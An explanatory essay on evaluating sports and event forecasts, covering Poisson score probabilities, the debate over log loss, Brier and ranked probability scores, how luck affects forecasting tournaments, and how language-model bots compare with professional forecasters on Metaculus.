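Suppose the home team averages 1.6 goals and the away team 1.1, and the number of goals one team scores is independent of the number the other scores. The probability of each final score is then the product of the probabilities that each team scores that many goals.

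| | Away 0 | Away 1 | Away 2 | Away 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 0 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Home 1 | 10.8% | 11.8% | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| Home 2 | 8.6% | 9.5% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Home 3 | 4.6% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

The most likely score is 1–1, at 11.8%, but a draw is the least likely result. Across all scores, the home team has a 49.0% chance of winning, the away team has a 26.2% chance, and the chance of a draw is 24.9%.

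This happens often in football. The most likely Poisson count is the average rounded down, so 1–1 is the most likely score whenever both teams' averages are between one and two goals. With averages of 1.95 and 1.05 goals, the home team wins 58% of the time, but the most likely score is still 1–1. Liang's model also includes a standard correction that makes 1–1 slightly more likely.

The best single prediction from a predictive distribution depends on the scoring rule. LLM-SoccerArena gives five points for the exact score, two for the right goal difference and one for the right outcome. In the example, 1–0 earns an average of 1.05 points and 1–1 earns 0.85, because 1–0 also earns points when the home team wins by a different score. Under RMSE, the best prediction is 1.6–1.1, which is not a possible final score.

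One of Liang's cases shows that a team's chance of winning can change considerably while the most likely score stays the same. Before Newcastle played Bournemouth, the statistical model predicted 1.65 goals for Newcastle and 1.40 for Bournemouth, and gave Bournemouth a 32.2% chance of winning. A version that also used a language model's reading of the team news changed the goals to 1.40 and 1.71, which raised Bournemouth's chance to 44.5%. Bournemouth won 2–1, so the revision increased the log probability of the actual result by 0.32 nats. The most likely score was 1–1 in both forecasts.

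Liang also had a language model choose among the likely scores. The outcomes implied by its top choices were right 50.0% of the time, far above 32.0% but below the 53.3% from the statistical model's outcome probabilities. It got 22 exact scores right against the statistical model's 15, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the language model ran after the matches and the results could have been in its training data, and because Liang had used the first 100 matches to design the system. The language model only ranked the scores, so it has no log score.

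Predicted scores can still contain useful information. In *Evaluating Strange Forecasts*, Reade, Singleton and Brown (2019) compared exact-score predictions with probability forecasts for the Premier League and found that each generally added information the other lacked.

Forecasters can also rank differently on the closeness of their predicted scores than on their hit rates. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from the similarly named study by Wang, Bian and colleagues, gives partial credit for a predicted score that is close to the real one. A group of human fans picked 69.7% of outcomes correctly and GPT-5.4 picked 65.7%, but GPT-5.4 scored higher for closeness (56.1 against 53.4). The comparison is loose because the forecasts were made at different times and did not all cover the same matches.

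### A score for win, draw and loss

Researchers disagree about whether a scoring rule should give a football forecast credit for a near miss. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, argue that it should. If the home team leads by one goal, one away goal makes the match a draw and a second makes it an away win. A home win is therefore closer to a draw than to an away win, and they want the scoring rule to reflect that order.

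They recommend the ranked probability score, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced in 1969. It compares running totals of the forecast probabilities with running totals of the result. With three outcomes, this simplifies to

RPS = ½ [(p_H − o_H)² + (p_A − o_A)²]

where p_H and p_A are the probabilities of a home and an away win, and each o is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The RPS is therefore half the three-way Brier score after removing the squared error for the draw. It is strictly proper, because the two remaining probabilities determine the third.

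Constantinou and Fenton defend the RPS with five invented matches. In one, two forecasters both give the home team a 60% chance, and it wins. The first gave 30% to the draw and 10% to the away team, and the second gave 10% to the draw and 30% to the away team. The two forecasts score equally on log loss and the three-way Brier score, but the first has the lower, and so better, RPS, at 0.085 against 0.125. In the most controversial match, the home team also wins. One forecast was 50% home, 45% draw and 5% away, and the other was 55%, 10% and 35%. The second gave more to the home win and scores better on log loss and the Brier score. The first scores better on the RPS, and Constantinou and Fenton prefer it too, because it would be more useful to someone betting against an away win.

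Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result can't show which forecast was better. If the true chances were 90% and 10%, a forecaster who said 100% would look best after most matches but would still be wrong. He would score forecasts for the bet against an away win separately, because a forecaster may be good at judging the chance of an away win and poor at separating home wins from draws.

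Wheatcroft then asked which score needs the fewest matches to identify a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. He took realistic probabilities from the odds on 39,343 English matches and simulated results from them. A perfect forecaster gave the true probabilities, and a rival gave the probabilities of a different but similar match. Log loss identified the perfect forecaster most often. When the two forecasts were very similar, the Brier score came second and the RPS last. When they were less similar, the RPS and the Brier score did about equally well, and log loss still tended to do better than both.

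His version of the match with equal home probabilities shows why. One forecast is 60% home, 25% draw and 15% away, and the other is 60% home, 15% draw and 25% away. Suppose each is the true distribution half the time. A home win is no evidence about which forecast was right, and log loss scores them equally. The RPS gives a better score to the forecast with less on the away team, which adds noise. The ratio of the expected lead to its standard deviation in a single match is 0.160 for log loss and 0.126 for the RPS, so the RPS would need about 60% more matches to identify the better forecaster with the same confidence.

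This makes a good case for log loss when one forecaster is perfect. No real forecaster is, and Wheatcroft doesn't settle which imperfect forecasts do better under each score. Someone who cares equally about the chances of a home win and an away win, and not about the draw for its own sake, could reasonably use the RPS. For a gambler who can bet on all three outcomes, log loss is the natural choice because it is linked to the growth of wealth.

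The dispute continues. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) reviews both sides and advises choosing the score that fits the purpose. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) still describes the RPS as the convention in a leading sports statistics journal, although the RPS is identical to the Brier score for the two-outcome contests that the paper studies. Clegg and colleagues report both the RPS and log loss.

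In LLM-SoccerArena, the ranking is almost the same on log loss and the RPS. Gemini, the closing odds and GPT-5.5 are the top three on both scores, and Claude, Mistral and Qwen are the bottom three. The order changes only in the middle, where the average of the seven models beats DeepSeek and Grok on log loss but narrowly loses to them on the RPS.

The definition of log loss can make a bigger difference. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) treats the home win, draw and away win as three yes-or-no questions and averages their log losses. If a forecaster gives 50%, 25% and 25% and the home team wins, the usual log loss is 0.693, but this version gives 0.423.

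## Forecasting tournaments: how many events separate skill from luck

The 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup were too few to separate seven language models that made similar forecasts. The mathematics department at the University of York has run smaller contests on World Cups and European Championships since 2010. Entrants give probabilities for a win, draw and loss in every match. MacKay, who won the first contest, later asked whether the contests' winners were the best forecasters or just lucky.

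### Luck and skill in one score

MacKay splits the Brier score of a single forecast into three parts. Let p be the true chance of an event and q the forecast, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

(q − x)² = p(1 − p) − (2q − 1)(x − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the event's uncertainty, which no forecaster can reduce. The middle term depends on the outcome and averages zero, but it can help or hurt the forecaster in any one match. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability.

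Squaring the error makes the penalty small. If the true chance is 50% and a forecaster says 60%, his penalty is 0.01, but the outcome moves his score up or down by 0.1. A rival who knows the true chance and says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

Over n such matches, his average penalty stays at 0.01 while the standard deviation of his luck shrinks to 0.1/√n. After 100 matches the two are equal, and he still has about a 16% chance of finishing ahead of her. After 400 matches his chance is about 2%. For her to lead with 95% probability, the penalty must be 1.645 standard deviations:

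0.01 = 1.645 × 0.1/√n, so n = 16.45² ≈ 271

That is more than four tournaments the size of the 2010 World Cup, which had 64 matches. It takes about 2.7/e² matches for a forecaster whose probabilities are off by e to fall reliably behind, or 68 matches for an error of 20 percentage points and about 1,080 for an error of five.

He finishes ahead on the Brier score if the sides he favored win more than 55% of the matches, and on the log score if they win more than 55.03%.

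In a real contest nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay compares two forecasters match by match. If their probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over n matches is at most about δ/√n. For forecasts that differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, luck alone would rarely produce a gap above 0.02. MacKay won in 2010 with a score of 0.298 (in the halved form), 0.002 better than the runner-up. Giving every outcome a probability of one third would have scored 0.333. He concludes that he was probably lucky, and that such a contest can determine each leading entrant's rank only to within three to five places.

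### Three hundred contestants

Luck matters even more when many people compete. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments scored by squared error, each with 100 yes-or-no questions whose true chances ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts were off by a fixed amount, randomly above or below the true chance. For example, a contestant with an error of ten percentage points would forecast either 25% or 45% when the true chance was 35%.

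| Error of the better forecaster | Error of the worse forecaster | Chance that the better one scores better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 73% |
| 0 points | 10 points | 87% |
| 0 points | 20 points | 99% |
| 10 points | 15 points | 78% |
| 10 points | 20 points | 92% |
| 20 points | 25 points | 76% |

Aldous describes counting correct yes-or-no predictions as an extremely inefficient way to compare forecasters, and we can use his model to estimate how inefficient. A contestant with an error of 20 points picks a different side from a perfect forecaster on about 20 of the 100 questions, all with probabilities fairly close to 50%. The perfect forecaster is right on 60% of those, so she can expect four more correct predictions than the contestant, with a standard deviation of 4.4. She would have the better squared error in 99% of tournaments, but she would have more correct predictions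 in about 79% and fewer in about 15%. The two measures would therefore disagree by chance in roughly one tournament in seven. The hit rate would need about six times as many questions to be as reliable as squared error.

Aldous then entered 300 contestants with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

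The best contestants make almost identical forecasts and get almost identical scores, so together they have little more chance of winning than one of them would alone. The scores of contestants with errors of around 10 points vary more. Most do worse, but there are many of them, and in each tournament a few happen to err towards the actual outcomes. If every true chance is 50%, a perfect forecaster's total is exactly 25. Contestants with an error of 10 points average 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and those with an error of 20 points average 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. In a field of 300, Aldous expects a winning total of around 23, which is lower than a perfect forecaster can get.

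The log score would eliminate many of these lucky contestants, because in this model they sometimes forecast 0% or 100%, and a single such forecast that proves wrong makes their final score minus infinity. We calculate that this would happen to about 40% of those with an error of ten points and 87% of those with an error of 20.

The paradox depends on some contestants being extremely accurate. When even the best had errors of 15 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, though Aldous thinks most people would expect them to win even more often. He also assumes that contestants err independently. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts would scatter less.

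There is also evidence that some real winners are skilled. Aldous quotes Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who each year put the top performers from a US government forecasting tournament into elite teams. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate on hundreds of new questions for two years in a row, whereas lucky winners should have fallen back towards the average.

### Prizes for first place

A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if contestants want the best expected score. A contestant who wants to finish first may do better by reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe.

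Suppose one match remains and the home team has a 60% chance of winning it. The leader will forecast 60%, and a challenger trails him by 0.10 in total squared error. If she also forecasts 60%, she is certain to lose. If she forecasts 80% and the home team wins, her squared error is 0.04 and his is 0.16, so she overtakes him. Forecasting 80% raises her expected squared error for the match from 0.24 to 0.28, but it also raises her chance of winning the prize from zero to 60%.

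The leader has the opposite incentive, to copy their closest rival's forecasts. MacKay was leading in 2010 with a few games left, and his head of department was second. To protect his lead, MacKay replaced his calculated probabilities with much more cautious ones, then realised that they were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which his head of department had been submitting throughout.

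York switched to the log score after 2014. Some players still put 100% on one outcome near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity. That is a terrible score, but it doesn't matter to someone who cares only about winning.

MacKay's remedy is to collect all forecasts before the first match. This stops contestants from reacting to the standings, but in a large field they could still gain by taking risks from the start. An honest and perfectly accurate entrant would have had almost no chance of winning Aldous's tournament of 300.

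The forecasting website Metaculus instead shares the prize money among many contestants. According to its *Scores FAQ*, each contestant's share is proportional to the square of their total score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Squaring still rewards risk a little, because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance. But for a good forecaster, the squared mean grows with the square of the number of questions, while the variance grows only in proportion to that number. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

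### Many forecasts of one match

A model that updates its forecast during a match seems to provide much more data. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, tested this on a simplified game of volleyball, in which the first team to 100 points wins if it leads by at least two. Two models forecast the winner after every point. One used Team A's true chance of winning a point, and the other used an incorrect value. Beuoy averaged each model's log loss over all the points in a match and counted how often the correct model had the lower average in 10,000 simulated matches.

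When A's true chance of winning a point was 50% and the wrong model assumed 53%, the correct model had the lower average log loss in only 49.9% of matches. When the true chance was 53% and the wrong model assumed 50%, the correct model had the lower loss in 80.5% of matches. Both percentages were the same under the Brier score.

The reason is that the model assuming 53% gives Team A a higher chance than the other model does at every stage of the match. At 10–15, for example, it gives A a 66.2% chance and the other model gives 35.2%. If A goes on to win, the model assuming 53% has the lower log loss after every point, and if A loses, the other model does. Which model has the lower average therefore depends only on who won. The 49.9% is how often A lost in the first simulation, and the 80.5% is how often it won in the second.

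A match lasts about 190 points, but 190 forecasts of its winner provide no more information for comparing these two models than one forecast does. Treating them as independent would make the standard error about 14 times too small.

More matches would solve the problem. Before the first point, one model gives A a 50% chance of winning the match and the other gives A 80%. If 50% is correct, that model's expected lead in log score is 0.22 nats per match, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so it needs about 26 matches to lead with 95% probability. The analyst could also score each model's forecast of the next point throughout a match. The points in this simulation are independent, and by a rough calculation the correct model would lead after a single match about two-thirds of the time.

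Beuoy's own solution is to have the models bet against each other. Kelly's rule sets the size of each bet, the odds are chosen so that the two bets match, and the models trade again whenever a probability changes. The model with more money at the end wins, which gives credit for being early. In his example, Bob's probabilities for a home win at the start of each quarter of a basketball game are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Their average log losses are identical, but Alice wins $9.45 of Bob's $50 because the price moves towards her forecasts after they have bet.

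This table shows how often each method identified the correct model after one match.

| True chance per point | Wrong model | Average log loss | Average Brier score | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | assumes 53% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| 53% | assumes 50% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 50% | overreacts to the last ten points | 73.1% | 80.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | drifts at random | 57.6% | 58.3% | 74.4% |

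Betting is best at exposing models whose probabilities shift for no good reason. It also works well over several matches if each model's money carries over from one match to the next. Beuoy tested 110 pairings of a correct and an incorrect probability of winning each point. After one match, betting was more accurate in 50 pairings and the averages were more accurate in 46. After five matches, betting was more accurate in 98 and the averages in 11.

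He also objects that a plain average gives every update equal weight, even when the probability has barely moved. Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood before the forecaster changed it. If a question closes early, the remaining time counts as zero. Otherwise, on questions that can end early only with a yes, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, people could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the figure later.

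### Professional forecasters and AI systems

Metaculus also runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, compete with ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. The questions cover politics, business, science and much else. One asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Metaculus combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and then calculates a head-to-head score:

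100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

The score is the difference between the teams' log scores, in hundredths of a nat. For numeric questions, it uses probability densities instead of probabilities. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
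| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result with a p-value of 0.935. We estimated the interval from that p-value, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals typically gave the actual outcome 1.22 times the probability that the bots gave it. A gambler who used Kelly's rule with the professionals' forecasts, at odds set by the bot team, would have multiplied his wealth about a hundred million times over that season's 93 questions. In summer 2026 the ratio was 1.003, which would increase his wealth by about 30% over a hundred questions.

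The summer result is a statistical tie, but the interval is wide enough that either team could be ahead by about six points. Wilson also finds no significant change between spring and summer. The improvement between 2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer, at about four standard errors. Part of it could come from the mix of question types, which varies from season to season. On yes-or-no questions alone, the gap shrank from 14.8 points in the second quarter of 2025, as Metaculus reported at the time, to 2.5 in spring 2026.

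The number of questions needed depends on the size of the gap and on how much the score varies from question to question. In the second quarter of 2025, the standard deviation was about 42 points, so 18 questions would have put a 20-point gap two standard errors from zero. In spring 2026, the standard deviation was only about 18 points, but a gap of 0.26 points would require nearly 20,000 questions to reach the same threshold.

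Metaculus selects the ten bots on one set of questions and uses a different set for the comparison, so bots that qualified by luck get no further benefit from that luck. This avoids one of the problems in Aldous's tournament. Some bots have put spikes of probability on whole numbers, as Gneiting and Raftery warned. When Metaculus finds a question where this has happened, it rescores the question using probabilities for each whole number instead of densities.

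### Hit rates and calibration

A gap in this score doesn't determine the gap in hit rates. If the professionals give 82% to an event that happens and the bots give 67%, the bots lose 20 points even though both teams picked the right side. But if the teams' forecasts differ on only ten of 100 questions, and on those ten the professionals give 51% to the actual outcome and the bots give 49%, the professionals' hit rate is ten percentage points higher while the average score gap is only 0.4 points.

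In spring 2026 the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the average was close to zero because many of the bots' wins were larger. A team can outscore the other without picking a different side, so the 64% is not a hit rate. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the bot tournament ended in a no. If the professionals forecast 5% and the bots forecast 8%, the professionals gain 3 points when the event doesn't happen and lose 47 when it does. Over many such questions, the professionals could win most and still fall behind on the average, even though both teams had predicted no every time.

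Metaculus reports no hit rate or calibration figure for either team in its spring results. A hit rate would cover only part of the tournament, because 27 of the 99 shared questions had numeric answers. A calibration figure based on the 63 yes-or-no questions would probably be even noisier than the ones from the 104 World Cup matches.
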